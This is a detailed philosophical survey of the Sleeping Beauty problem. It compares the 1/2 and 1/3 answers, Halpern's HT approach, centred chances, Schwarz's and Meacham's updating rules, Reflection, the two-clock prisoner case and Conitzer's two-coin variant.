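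This is correct about the proposition that Beauty sees red at some time during the experiment. But when she is awake with her eyes shut, she wonders which colour is in front of her now, and it can't be both. On Zhang's account she then gives heads 1/2, although she knows that her credence will be 1/3 as soon as she opens her eyes. The HT approach has the same result, since each of the three worlds that remain after she sees red contains a centre at which she sees it. Lewis can avoid this result by denying that seeing red should lower her credence in heads to 1/3. If she splits each tails world evenly between its two days, seeing red leaves 1/4 on heads and 1/8 on one day of each tails world, so her credence in heads is still 1/2. Technicolor Beauty is therefore a better argument against the HT approach than against Lewis.

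### A dream before waking

Ackermans directs one argument at Lewis in particular. Suppose that early on both Monday and Tuesday, before the researchers either wake Beauty or leave her asleep, she has a lucid dream in which she knows she is dreaming and can reason as well as ever. The researchers erase her memory of Monday however the coin lands, so in the dream she can't tell which day it is. Because she has the dream however the coin lands, Lewis would have to say that she has no new relevant evidence and that her credence in heads is still 1/2. Part of that 1/2 belongs to the possibility that the coin landed heads and it is Tuesday.

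Then the researchers wake her, and she rules out the possibility that the coin landed heads and it is Tuesday. Let x be her credence in the dream that the coin landed heads and it is Monday, which is less than 1/2. Her new credence in heads is x / (x + 1/2), which is also less than 1/2. If she thought in the dream that Monday and Tuesday were equally likely whichever way the coin had landed, x was 1/4 and her new credence is 1/3. The argument uses only the kind of updating that Lewis applied when Beauty hears that it is Monday.

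A defender of Lewis could say that the dream makes this a different problem. That reply had some force against an earlier version by Cian Dorr, in which the researchers wake Beauty on both days but give her a weaker drug after heads, so that on Tuesday her memories of Monday come back after a minute. Darren Bradley objected that Dorr's Beauty can find out that it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads, which the original Beauty never can. The dreaming Beauty can't find this out either, because she stays asleep in that case. Ackermans adds that the dream contains no evidence about the coin, and that a Beauty who doesn't dream could still work out what she would have concluded if she had. Lewis's defender therefore has to hold that two people with the same relevant evidence should have different credences because of how they got that evidence.

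Schwarz (2025) gives a defence of that kind in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*. He treats memory loss as a limitation that prevents Beauty from meeting the usual standards, and asks which way of updating would make her credences most accurate in expectation. If she averages accuracy over the occasions in each world when she applies the policy she chose on Sunday, her credence in heads should be 1/2 on waking and 2/3 on learning that it is Monday, as Lewis said. But Ackermans points out that in Schwarz's version the researchers erase her memory only after tails. If they erase her memory of Monday however the coin lands, as in Lewis's version, the average also includes a waking on Wednesday after heads, and her credence on waking should be 1/3. If they erase her memory of every waking, as in Elga's, it should be 3/7. Yet Beauty has the same evidence on Monday morning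 in all three versions, and she knows that it isn't Wednesday. Ackermans proposes averaging only over wakings she cannot tell apart. This gives 1/2 in every version without dreams, but still gives 1/3 if she dreams.

### "Given that" and "on learning that"

Halpern disputes Elga and Lewis's shared assumption that Beauty's credence in heads given that it is Monday must equal the credence she would have on learning that it is Monday. He agrees that she should give heads 1/2 if she learns it is Monday, but she has not learned this when she wakes, and her credence given that it is Monday may differ. He uses Richmond Thomason's example of a man who thinks his wife is much cleverer than he is. Given that she is unfaithful, the man thinks it very unlikely that he will learn of it. But if he does learn that she is unfaithful, he is certain that he has learned it.

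In Halpern's four-run system, for example, the researchers sometimes tell Beauty the day. On the HT approach with an even split, her credence in heads conditional on its being Monday is 2/3, but her credence in heads once she learns that it is Monday is 1/2. On the Elga approach, both are 1/2. A supporter of the HT approach can therefore accept Elga's claim about a Beauty who knows the day but reject his conclusion about one who doesn't.

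The system shows that the two credences can differ under the HT approach, but Thomason's example does not explain why they should. The husband's credences differ because when he learns of an affair, he also learns that he has found out about it. The difference disappears if he conditions on "I learn that she is unfaithful" instead. Winkler considers a Beauty who knows in advance that the researchers will always tell her the day a quarter of an hour after she wakes. For her, it is Monday if and only if she is about to hear that it is Monday, so Winkler thinks the distinction does not affect Elga's argument. The HT approach still gives her a credence in heads of 2/3 given Monday and 1/2 once she hears that it is Monday, because it recalculates her credences from the probabilities of the worlds whenever her evidence changes.

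Another of Winkler's examples shows how odd this can be. Charlie has taken a new sleeping pill. It works for half of those who take it, and the rest wake once in the night and forget about it by morning. He wakes in a room with blackout blinds and doesn't know whether it is morning. If he raises the blind and sees darkness, he will know that the pill has failed. If he sees the sun, his credence that it worked rises from 1/3 to 1/2 on Elga's view and from 1/2 to 2/3 on Lewis's. On the HT approach it stays at 1/2, so looking out of the window could lower his credence that the pill worked but never raise it.

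### The chance of heads

Elga's second step depends on a connection between credence and chance. According to Lewis's Principal Principle (1980), the standard account of that connection, if you know the chance of an outcome, your credence in it should equal that chance, unless you have "inadmissible" evidence, such as having seen how the coin landed. Lewis therefore needed to explain why Beauty may be 2/3 confident that a fair coin will land heads. He answered that "it is Monday" is inadmissible because it is evidence about the future, namely that she is not now in it.

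Wilhelm, in *Centering the Principal Principle*, finds this unpersuasive. "It is Monday" seems to be about the present, and evidence about the future is often admissible even when it changes our credences. Suppose Billy expects someone to toss two fair coins and is 3/4 confident of at least one head. He then hears that one coin is lost and only the other will be tossed, so his credence falls to 1/2. He has used the chances correctly, even though his evidence is about the future.

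Schwarz argues in *Chance, credence, and centers* that Lewis's credences for Beauty are faulty even before she learns what day it is. If she is unsure of the time, her credence in heads should be the average of the chances of heads at the times it might be, weighted by her credence in each time. Suppose the researchers toss the coin on Monday evening. If it is now Monday, the chance of heads is 1/2. If it is Tuesday and she is awake, the coin has landed tails and the chance of heads is 0. Her credence in heads should therefore be half her credence that it is Monday. Elga's credences meet this requirement, because he gives Monday 2/3 and heads 1/3, but Lewis gives Monday 3/4, which would require a credence of 3/8 in heads rather than his 1/2. If the researchers toss the coin on Sunday, however, the chance of heads on Monday is already 1 or 0, depending on how the coin fell, and both Elga's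 and Lewis's credences satisfy the averaging rule.

Zhang also attacks Elga over the timing of the toss, developing a criticism by Marc Burock. When Elga's Beauty hears that it is Monday, she also learns that nobody has tossed the coin yet, which she could not learn if the researchers had tossed it on Sunday. Zhang therefore considers a version in which they toss it on Sunday evening but use it only to decide about Tuesday, and calculates that heads then has a probability of 2/3 given Monday. But the calculation starts by giving H1 a probability of 1/2 and T1 a probability of 1/4, which are the numbers in dispute. The reply also has the awkward consequence that Beauty's credence depends on when the coin is tossed, although she wakes on the same days with the same chances. If heads has a probability of 1/2 given Monday when the toss comes later, Elga's steps give her a waking credence of 1/3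 in heads in that version, and she would need a different credence for a Sunday toss.

Zhang also compares Elga's reasoning to a famous mistake by the mathematician d'Alembert, who considered a game that ends if the first toss lands heads and otherwise continues to a second toss. D'Alembert treated the three possible outcomes as equally likely and concluded that the probability of getting heads at least once in two tosses is 2/3, instead of 3/4. The comparison is imperfect. After a first toss of tails, only one of d'Alembert's two remaining outcomes can happen, so they have to share a probability of 1/2. After tails in Beauty's experiment, both wakings happen, and the question is whether they have to share the probability in the same way. Elga also based the equal probabilities of H1 and T1 on the chance of a coin that nobody had tossed, not merely on the lack of a reason to distinguish them.

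### Chances for centred propositions

Wilhelm turns these considerations into a general problem about chance. He starts from the claims that when Beauty wakes, her credence that it is Monday is below 1, and her credence in heads given that it is Monday is 1/2. Since she can be awake after heads only on Monday, her credence in heads is the product of these two credences, and so it is below 1/2. But she knows that the coin is fair, and the Principal Principle seems to require a credence of exactly 1/2. She could meet that requirement and keep her conditional credence at 1/2 only if she were certain that it is Monday, which Wilhelm calls obviously irrational.

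His solution is to let centred propositions have chances. He distinguishes an uncentred proposition that the coin lands heads, which has a chance of 1/2, from a centred one, which has a chance of 1/3 for Beauty when she wakes. He suggests two ways to find a centred chance. One is to work out which credence would be rational and infer the chance from it, which can't help anyone deciding between 1/3 and 1/2. The other uses the view that chances are part of the best summary of everything that happens. If everyone in some world went through Beauty's experiment each week, a good summary would include the fact that two-thirds of these wakings fall on a Monday, so "it is Monday" would have a chance of 2/3 at such a waking.

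Schwarz replies in *Wilhelm and Lando on centred credence and chance* that Wilhelm can derive 1/2 from the Principal Principle only by assuming that Beauty's evidence on Monday amounts to a complete history of the world up to that morning. But she also has the centred evidence that she is awake now, and a defender of 1/3 can say that this evidence is inadmissible, in which case there is no paradox to solve. Schwarz also cannot see how "the coin lands heads" could be centred, since the experiment has only one coin and the proposition therefore cannot be true at one time and false at another in the same world. He would have expected the chance that it is Monday to be 1/7.

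If the researchers toss a second fair coin on Tuesday, which affects nothing, Beauty can ask whether today's coin will land heads without knowing which coin that is. This gives her a centred proposition about heads. Schwarz sets out the possibilities for someone who accepts 1/3. Beauty starts by giving each of the four combinations of results a probability of 1/4, which she divides evenly between the two days. She then rules out the two positions in which she would be asleep, leaving six equally probable positions.

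| | Both heads | Monday heads, Tuesday tails | Monday tails, Tuesday heads | Both tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Tuesday | asleep | asleep | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Monday's coin lands heads in two of the six positions, so the credence that it lands heads is 1/3. Today's coin lands heads in those two positions and on Tuesday in the third column, so the credence that it lands heads is 1/2. Wilhelm's theory would fit this case only if the uncentred proposition that Monday's coin lands heads had a chance of 1/3, which is hard to believe of a fair coin.

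Someone who gives heads on Monday's coin a credence of 1/2 and divides each world's credence evenly among its positions will give 1/4 to each of the two Monday positions in the first two columns and 1/8 to each of the four positions in the other columns. Their credence that today's coin lands heads is then 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 5/8. Titelbaum considers this sort of result an embarrassment. If the researchers show Beauty a fair coin and say they will toss it today, it is natural to think that she should be 50% confident of heads. Schwarz, who defends 1/2 for the original puzzle, admits that the result is counterintuitive but keeps his view.

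In 2022, Tamar Lando drew a more sweeping conclusion from today's coin. She thinks Beauty's credence that it lands heads should clearly be 1/2, and that this must be because of the chance of heads. But she finds it implausible that a proposition such as "it is Monday" could have a chance when no chance process produced it. She concludes that no theory with centred objects of belief can account for all the rational constraints on credence. Her argument fails because the 1/2 for today's coin can be derived, as in the table, from ordinary chances for the four worlds and an even division within each.

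Peter J. Lewis assigns credence 1/2 to "heads" but 1/3 to "heads and today is Monday". He thinks that defenders of 1/3 must abandon or modify conditionalization and Reflection, and that defenders of 1/2 must do the same with the Principal Principle. He hopes to keep all three principles by treating the two propositions separately. But when Beauty is awake, she knows that each proposition is true if and only if the other is. Winkler says of a similar compromise that most mathematicians would not let equivalent events have different probabilities.

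### An argument for 1/3 from chance alone

Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and objective chance*, keeps chances uncentred but restricts when they should guide credence. On his principle, credence should match chance when a person's evidence picks out at most one centre in each possible world. We usually meet this condition, because we know roughly who and when we are. Beauty meets it on Sunday night and again when she knows that it is Monday, so she should give heads 1/2 both times. She does not meet it when she first wakes, because two centres in the tails world then fit her evidence.

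Her credence on waking follows from what she should believe if she learned either of two things. If she learned that it was Monday, she would have one centre in each world and should give heads 1/2, so H1 and T1 are equally probable. If she learned instead that she was at either H1 or T2, the same would hold, so H1 and T2 are equally probable. H1, T1 and T2 therefore each have probability 1/3. Unlike Elga, Thomas needs no principle of equal shares, so Weatherson's doubts about such principles do not directly apply.

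Someone who uses the HT approach will not accept the argument. She also gives heads 1/2 after either piece of news, but she denies that these credences have to match her earlier conditional ones. Lewis accepted that they match but rejected the 1/2 after "it is Monday". Thomas objects that Beauty's evidence on learning that it is Monday has much the same structure as her evidence on Sunday night, when everyone agrees that the chance should guide her.

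### Ten thousand wakings

Thomas derives the general formula of the Elga approach from his principle. In Halpern's example, a biased coin is tossed, and Beauty wakes once after heads and 9,900 times after tails. She is 99% confident in heads on Sunday, but under this formula she becomes about 99% confident in tails on waking, although she knew all along that she would wake.

Someone who accepts Elga's two steps has no reason to reject this conclusion. If Beauty learned that this was her first waking, she should give heads 0.99, so the heads waking is 99 times as probable as the first tails waking. All 9,900 tails wakings are equally probable, so together they are 100 times as probable as the heads waking. Some people accept 1/3 for a fair coin because it seems a modest correction. This result should trouble them, because the same reasoning can overturn almost any chance.

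The Elga approach should also trouble anyone who applies it to the universe as a whole. Suppose two theories of the cosmos have equal chances of being true, but one implies a million times as many people with exactly my evidence. The approach makes me almost certain of that theory before I test it. Thomas accepts this consequence and calls doing so biting the bullet. He takes consolation in the fact that the approach doesn't change the probabilities of ordinary coin tosses, because the expected number of my duplicates does not usually depend on how a coin lands.

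Lewis's answer leads to an equally extreme credence at a different point. Suppose the researchers toss a fair coin after the first waking, and tails still leads to 9,900 wakings. On Lewis's view, Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 when she wakes. If she then hears that this is her first waking, it rises to 9,900/9,901, so she is more than 99.98% confident that a fair coin nobody has tossed yet will land heads.

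The same reasoning on a larger scale is known as the Doomsday Argument. In Thomas's version, there is a 1/2 chance that humanity dies out early, after 100 billion people have lived, and a 1/2 chance that it lasts until 100 quadrillion have. Someone starts with credence 1/2 in each outcome and thinks that, within each world, they are equally likely to be any of its people. They then learn that they are the 70 billionth person, which is a million times more likely if humanity dies out early, so they become almost certain that it will. Thomas's principle instead gives each outcome 1/2 after they learn this, since exactly one person in each world fits the new evidence. To reach 1/2 by conditionalization, they must have been almost certain of the longer future before learning their position. Thomas does not find this alarming, because somebody who knew nothing about their own position would already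 be in a very strange state.

Only the HT approach keeps to the chances both before and after such news, and it does so by not conditionalizing. Zhang suggests that versions of the puzzle with many wakings are not really analogous to the original and should not be used to analyse it. But each rule gives an answer for any number of wakings, and Zhang does not say at what number the analogy fails.

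## Updating credences as time passes

The HT approach does not conditionalize Beauty's credences about the day. Whether that is a mistake depends on how such credences should change, and conditionalization cannot be the whole answer. Suppose someone looks at an accurate clock at 11:50. She is certain that it is not yet noon, so she gives credence 0 to every centred world whose time is noon or later. Ten minutes later she should be certain that it is noon. But conditionalization cannot raise a credence from 0, and to conditionalize on "it is now noon" she would have to divide by 0.

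Meacham (2008), in *Sleeping beauty and the dynamics of de se beliefs*, concludes from a similar case, in which a clock changes from 9:00 to 9:01, that Lewis was wrong to think that centred worlds change "very little" in decision theory. The problem also affects people who are unsure of the time, such as Lewis's insomniac, whose credences should shift through the night although he learns nothing he could conditionalize on.

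Halpern gives a general reason why agents do not update centred credences by conditionalization as time passes. At the next moment, an agent's local state is either the same as now or different. If it is the same, the agent's information set is also the same, and no credence changes. If it is different, the new set has no centres in common with the old one. Either way, the agent does not rule out some centres in the old set and keep the others, as conditionalization requires.

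Miriam Schoenfield suggested that someone who learns x should update on the fact that she learned x. Bradley argues that this does not solve the problem. "I have just learned that it is noon" is centred, like "it is noon", and at 11:50 she was equally certain that both were false. If she updates instead on the uncentred fact that she learns at noon that it is noon, she may have expected this all along, in which case her credences do not change.

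### What Lewis said in 1996

Lewis acknowledged the difficulty in a footnote to *Desire as Belief II* (1996), which Schwarz quotes. Graham Oddie had claimed that an earlier argument by Lewis assumed that credences change only by conditionalizing. Lewis denied making that assumption, and added that Oddie might be right that credences in tensed propositions can change in other ways. In his example, he sees that it is minutes before midnight and turns out the light. As he lies awake, his credence moves from "it is now before midnight" to "it is now after midnight". He thought it "far from obvious" that this change follows probability kinematics, let alone conditionalization.

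Probability kinematics is Jeffrey's rule for updating on uncertain evidence. A glimpse by candlelight might raise someone's credence that a cloth is green from 0.5 to 0.7 without changing her credences conditional on its being green or on its not being green. The rule does not help someone who was certain it was before midnight, because he has no credences conditional on its being later.

Schwarz finds little evidence in Lewis's writings that he ever thought plain conditionalization was the right rule for centred credences. The footnote appeared seventeen years after the 1979 paper, so it cannot prove what Lewis thought in 1979, and Schwarz does not claim that it does. Lewis's 2001 reply to Elga fits Schwarz's reading. Lewis carries Beauty's credence in heads over from Sunday to Monday, although she must give up her certainty that it is Sunday. He conditionalizes only when she is already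 awake and hears what day it is.

### A forecast of rain

A small example helps to compare the rules that philosophers have proposed instead. At eleven o'clock, a gardener indoors knows the time and can see that it is dry. The forecast gives a 60% chance that it will be raining at noon. She draws the curtains and reads until the church clock strikes twelve, when she may also hear drumming on the roof. She thinks drumming is 90% likely if it is raining and 20% likely if it is dry, because a neighbour's sprinkler sometimes hits the tiles. Her credences at eleven are therefore:

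| | Drumming at noon | No drumming at noon |
|---|---|---|
| Rain at noon | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Dry at noon | 0.08 | 0.32 |

When the clock strikes and she hears drumming, she should be about 87% confident (0.54 / 0.62) that it is raining. But her credence in "it is raining" was 0 at eleven, so she cannot get this figure by conditionalizing.

### Moving the centre, then conditioning

Schwarz's rule first moves the centre forward in every possibility and then applies conditionalization:

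P2(A) = P1(+A | +E)

P1 is the old credence function, P2 is the new one, and E is everything the person learns at the later time. Schwarz defines +A as true at a centred world if A is true at the next point in that world where new information arrives. If A is "it is raining", then +A is "it will be raining when I next learn something". The gardener first moves the 0.54 from eleven o'clock in the worlds with rain and drumming to noon in the same worlds, and does the same for the other three groups, which removes her certainty that it is not yet noon. She then rules out the two groups without drumming and rescales the rest, which gives a credence of 0.87 in rain.

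The rule also works if she does not know how much time has passed. Suppose the church clock is broken and the next thing she hears is a slamming door. At eleven she was 80% confident that the door would slam at noon and 20% confident that it would slam at one, whatever the weather. If the forecast gives a 60% chance of rain at noon and 30% at one, then when she hears the door, her credence that it is raining should be 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54. Schwarz adds that such rules apply only between neighbouring stages. If she had heard thunder in between, she would have to update on the thunder first.

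Schwarz argues in *Changing minds in a changing world* that the familiar arguments for conditioning lead to this rule once we take centred information into account. Meacham proposed the same rule in 2010, and Namjoong Kim had combined a shift of this kind with Jeffrey's probability kinematics in 2009.

One of those familiar arguments concerns accuracy. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved in 2006 that, among the ways of responding to evidence that are open to a person, conditionalization has the highest expected accuracy by that person's earlier credences. Schwarz changes one thing in their proof, which is that he scores the new credences against how things are after the update. Say that the gardener plans to have credence r in "it is raining" if she hears drumming, and that her penalty is the square of the distance between r and the truth (1 if it is raining, 0 if not). Her expected penalty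 from the cases with drumming is

0.54 × (1 − r)² + 0.08 × r²

which is smallest when r = 0.54 / 0.62. If we scored her noon credence against the weather at eleven, the best value of r would be 0.

Sleeping Beauty causes trouble for this simple form of the rule. On Sunday night, Beauty knows that she will next learn something on Monday morning. The rule therefore gives heads a credence of 1/2 when she wakes and makes her certain that it is Monday, which is Hawley's view. If the coin landed tails, she would be just as certain on Tuesday that it was Monday.

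Schwarz rejects the result because, if the coin lands tails, Beauty will have the same credences on Tuesday as on Monday. Her Sunday state then has two successors, and we have to decide how to combine their accuracy scores. If we average the scores within each world, H1 gets a weight of 1/2, and T1 and T2 get 1/4 each, as Lewis said. If we add the scores, each of the three gets 1/2, and rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives heads 1/3.

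Schwarz chooses the average because of a case without memory loss. Fred lives on a planet called Sunday, which has two moons, Monday and Tuesday. Tonight a machine will scan and destroy his body and build a copy on Monday. If a fair coin lands tails, the machine will also build a copy on Tuesday. If we add up the accuracy of the copies, Fred should plan to wake up 2/3 confident of tails. By the same reasoning, someone undecided between a theory on which people constantly split and one on which they do not should grow more confident of the first, without any unexpected evidence. Schwarz thinks this is wrong. But someone who applies the Elga approach to duplicates already accepts such conclusions, so Fred's case gives her no new reason to change her mind.

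### Updating the worlds, then placing the centre

Another family of rules applies conditionalization only to credences about which world is actual. Schwarz, in *Self-locating belief and diachronic Dutch Books*, describes the version he calls the most popular in philosophy. The person first conditionalizes on the strongest uncentred proposition that her evidence entails. Then, in each remaining world, she moves the centre to the point where her evidence is true. The gardener's evidence entails that there is drumming at noon on this date. Conditionalizing on that proposition leaves the worlds in the left-hand column of the table, with credences of 0.87 and 0.13, and she places herself at noon in each.

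This version requires the evidence to be true at only one point in each world, so it does not cover Beauty, whose waking experience occurs twice after tails. Halpern's use of the HT approach covers such cases, and so does Meacham's compartmentalized conditionalization. Meacham starts from hypothetical priors, which are the credences a person should have if she had no evidence at all. She can regain possibilities that she had ruled out, because she always returns to the same priors. The rule has three steps:

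1. Take the priors and set every centred world that conflicts with the present evidence to 0.
2. Rescale the credences in the worlds that still contain a live centre, keeping the ratios of their priors.
3. Divide each world's credence among its live centres, in proportion to the priors of those centres.

Meacham contrasts compartmentalized conditionalization with conditionalizing the priors over centred worlds. Suppose that worlds A and B each have two centres, and all four centres have a prior of 1/4. The evidence then rules out one of the centres in A. Conditionalizing over centres gives A a credence of 1/3 and B a credence of 2/3. Compartmentalized conditionalization leaves both at 1/2, because the evidence has ruled out neither world. The HT approach gives the worlds the same credences as compartmentalized conditionalization.

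Sarah Moss and Stalnaker replace centred propositions with uncentred stand-ins. When the clock strikes twelve, the gardener is certain that "it is raining" is true if and only if it rains at noon on this date. She has had a credence in that uncentred proposition all morning, so she can conditionalize that credence on the drumming and adopt the result as her credence in "it is raining". The method depends on finding a stand-in, but if the clock is broken, she can use "it is raining when the door first slams after eleven". Schwarz's post *Unique centers* describes a more general recipe. If she is certain that nobody else ever has exactly her present experiences, "it is raining" can become "it is raining wherever and whenever someone has these experiences". Beauty cannot use this recipe to find out what day it is, because she has the same experiences twice if the coin lands tails.

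### Carrying over only what cannot change

Titelbaum's Certainty-Loss Framework directly connects earlier and later credences only for claims whose truth-value cannot change between the two times. For the gardener, these include "it rains at noon" and "there is drumming at noon", but not "it is raining". She updates her credence in the first on the second and gets 0.87. She is now certain that "it is raining" is equivalent to "it rains at noon", so she gives it the same credence.

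This explains why Titelbaum put coloured paper into Beauty's room. In the ordinary story, when she wakes up, she knows of no fixed claim that is equivalent to "today is Monday". If she sees red paper, she knows that "today is Monday" is equivalent to "Beauty's friend shows her red paper on Monday".

All the rules agree about the rain. They disagree about Beauty:

| Rule | Heads, on waking | Monday, on waking | Heads, on hearing that it is Monday |
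|---|---|---|---|
| Shift to a single successor | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Shift, averaging over successors | 1/2 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Shift, adding up successors | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Worlds first, with equal shares | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Titelbaum, with coloured paper | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

### Halpern's theorem

Agents following the HT approach do not update their credences about centres by conditionalization, but Halpern proves that they do update their credences about worlds this way if they have perfect recall (Theorem 4.2). Such an agent's HT credence in any uncentred proposition U at the next moment equals its present HT credence in U, conditional on being in one of the runs that it will still consider possible then.

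To prove this, let L be the set of runs that pass through the agent's present information set, and M the set of runs that pass through its next one. The HT credence in U is P(U | L) now and P(U | M) next. If every run in M is also in L, the second comes from the first by conditionalizing on M. Perfect recall guarantees that every run in M is in L, because any run in M contains a point where the agent has the same history as it will have at the next moment. That history includes its present state, so the run has passed through the present information set.

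Agents who forget may have to reconsider possibilities they had ruled out. In Halpern's example, a man sees a fair coin land heads and later forgets the result, although he always knows the time. His credence in heads falls from 1 to 1/2, which conditionalization cannot explain because it never lowers a credence of 1.

The theorem fails for the Elga approach even without forgetting. Beauty has perfect recall in Halpern's two-run model, which leaves out her sleep. Waking rules out neither run, yet on the Elga approach her credence in heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Halpern counts this in favour of the HT approach. The argument will persuade only those who think that a change in the number of fitting centres should not itself affect credences about worlds, which is the point the two sides dispute.

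### Reflection

Under Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, in the general form that Halpern uses, a person's present credence in a proposition should lie between the lowest and highest credences she might have at a given later time. If she is sure that her credence will be 1/3 tomorrow, it should be 1/3 today.

Reflection fails for centred propositions for the same reason as conditionalization. In Schwarz's example, dark clouds are gathering and he knows that he will soon correctly believe that it is raining, but he should not believe it yet. Similarly, at eleven the gardener's credence in "it is raining" is 0, though she expects it to be either 0.87 or 0.16 at noon. We can repair the principle by moving the centre. At eleven, her credence that it *will be* raining at noon is 0.6, which is the average of the two later credences weighted by the chance of each: 0.62 × 0.87 + 0.38 × 0.16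 = 0.6, before rounding.

Halpern avoids the problem by applying Reflection only to uncentred propositions. His Corollary 4.4 shows that if an agent has perfect recall, its HT credence at time 0 is a weighted average of the HT credences it might have at any later time m. Under the Elga approach, Beauty is again a counterexample, because she knows on Sunday that her credence in heads will be 1/3 on Monday. The result can also fail without perfect recall. A woman who has just seen a coin land heads has credence 1 in heads, although she knows that in a year she will have forgotten the result and her credence will be 1/2.

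In the gardener's case, the weights in the average are the probabilities of getting each piece of evidence. Halpern warns that this may not hold when an agent does not know the time, and gives an example that Frank Arntzenius credited to John Collins.

### The prisoner with two clocks

A prisoner has two clocks in his cell. Both run at the right speed, but clock A starts at six in the evening and clock B at seven. He knows that exactly one of them is right and gives each a credence of 1/2. He also knows that the jailer has tossed a fair coin. If it landed heads, the lights go out at midnight, and if it landed tails, they stay on. There are four runs, each with probability 1/4. At half past eleven, the prisoner sees the following:

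| Run | Clock A | Clock B | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1: A is right, heads | 11:30 | 12:30 | on |
| r2: A is right, tails | 11:30 | 12:30 | on |
| r3: B is right, heads | 10:30 | 11:30 | on |
| r4: B is right, tails | 10:30 | 11:30 | on |

In the first case, clock A is right. The prisoner sees clock A reading 11:30, clock B reading 12:30, and the light on. If clock B were right, it would be 12:30, and the light would be off if the coin had landed heads. He can therefore rule out r3 but not r4. Three equally probable runs remain, and the coin landed heads in only one of them, so his credence in heads is 1/3. Halpern's text gives 2/3, which is a slip, because his list of points contains one with heads and two with tails.

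Now suppose clock B is right. The prisoner sees the clocks read 10:30 and 11:30 with the light on. It is before midnight on either clock, so the light is no evidence about how the coin landed, and his credence in heads is 1/2.

At the start of the evening, his credence in heads is 1/2, and he knows that at half past eleven it will be either 1/3 or 1/2. The two are equally likely, so his expected later credence is 5/12. This violates Reflection if the principle requires present credence to equal expected later credence. Halpern's version of the principle holds, but only with a weight of 0 on 1/3 and a weight of 1 on 1/2.

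Halpern thinks these weights look strange only because we are used to agents who know the time. The prisoner is certain to see 10:30 and 11:30 with the light on at some point that evening, whichever clock is right. So seeing this is not one of several alternative results, and its weight is not the chance that it will happen. The proof of the corollary gives the same answer. The runs possible when he sees 11:30 and 12:30 with the light on are all among those possible when he sees 10:30 and 11:30 with the light on, and only the larger set is needed for the average.

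Arntzenius also found that the prisoner seems, oddly, not to trust his own later opinion. If clock A is right, then at half past eleven the prisoner's credence that clock B is right will be 1/3. So at seven o'clock, supposing that he will have that credence at half past eleven, he should be certain that B is wrong. Halpern replies that the prisoner should trust any later opinion he can recognise when he has it, but that he cannot recognise this one because he will not know when it is half past eleven.

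A small change to the story supports this reply. Suppose the prisoner knows that clock A is right, and that if the coin lands heads, the light goes out at midnight by the jailer's clock. The jailer's clock agrees with either A or B, but the prisoner does not know which. At half past eleven, the light will be off with probability 1/4, and he will then be certain of heads. Otherwise, his credence in heads will be 1/3. The average is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, as it should be. His evidence is essentially the same as in the original story, but he now knows which moment he is asking about.

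The prisoner example does not help us choose between the HT and Elga approaches. None of the prisoner's information sets contains more than one point from the same run, so the two approaches give him the same credences throughout.

### Two coins and the Halfer Rule

The HT approach, which Conitzer states as the Halfer Rule, violates Reflection in the two-coin variant of Sleeping Beauty. Beauty wakes on both days and sees one coin each day, but she cannot tell which coin it is or remember the other waking.

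| | Both heads | Heads, then tails | Tails, then heads | Both tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Monday | sees heads | sees heads | sees tails | sees tails |
| Tuesday | sees heads | sees tails | sees heads | sees tails |

The Halfer Rule removes only the last world if she sees heads, and only the first if she sees tails. Either way, her credence that the coins match falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so she knows on Sunday that it will be 1/3 on both days.

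Conitzer thinks this is worse than the way someone who answers 1/3 violates Reflection in the original puzzle. In that puzzle, Beauty sleeps through Tuesday if the coin lands heads, and if she could somehow notice this in her sleep, she would be certain of heads. Her credence in heads would then be 1/3 at each of the three wakings and 1 on the Tuesday she sleeps through, so its average over both days in both worlds would be 1/2. This defence doesn't work for the two coins, because Beauty is awake on both days in every world.

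The example does not contradict Halpern's results, because Beauty lacks perfect recall. Suppose she sees tails. It could be Monday, and this is the first coin she has seen, or it could be Tuesday, and she saw heads yesterday. These different histories end in the same state, which Halpern's definition of perfect recall does not allow. Her forgetting also explains how the violation is possible. For an agent with perfect recall, the sets of worlds left open by two possible pieces of evidence either don't overlap or one contains the other. But "heads" leaves the first three worlds open and "tails" leaves the last three, so the sets overlap and neither contains the other.

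Conitzer then adds a step in which Beauty forgets nothing. On each day, a little after showing her the coin, the experimenters tell her what day it is. If she saw heads, hearing that it is Monday leaves only the first two worlds, and hearing that it is Tuesday leaves only the first and third. Either way, her credence that the coins match rises to 1/2. So while she waits to hear, she is 1/3 confident that the coins match and certain that she will soon be 1/2 confident. Her credences about worlds change by conditionalization in each case, but they violate Reflection because the world with two heads is compatible with both announcements.

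Halpern's theorems still do not apply, since she may have forgotten an earlier waking. But it is hard to see why a memory lost the night before should excuse a shift in credence that she can foresee while awake. This is the most serious objection to the HT approach in the literature on updating.

Conitzer considers how someone might give heads 1/2 in the original puzzle without accepting the Halfer Rule. One way is to treat the present waking as chosen at random from all the wakings in the actual world, as Barlow's halfer measure does. At a randomly chosen waking, Beauty was certain to see heads if both coins landed heads, and had a 1/2 chance of seeing it if only one did. After she sees heads, her credence that the coins match is therefore (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8) = 1/2.

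If the experimenters wake her only on days when that day's coin landed heads, she sees heads at every waking, so the three worlds count equally and her credence that the coins match is 1/3. The drawback of this rule is that what she should believe when she sees heads now depends on whether they would have woken her to see tails. The rule also implies that, in a case of John Pittard's, two people who share all their information should have different credences.

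### Whether earlier credences matter

All of this assumes that a person's earlier credences constrain her later ones. Brian Hedden and Moss have argued that they do not. Builes, in *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*, takes two principles from Hedden. The first is that what a person ought to believe at a time does not directly depend on what she believes at other times. The second is that her opinions about her own past and future beliefs should play the same role as her opinions about other people's beliefs. One motive for this view is that what it is rational to believe should not depend on puzzles about personal identity, such as whether a person survives teleportation.

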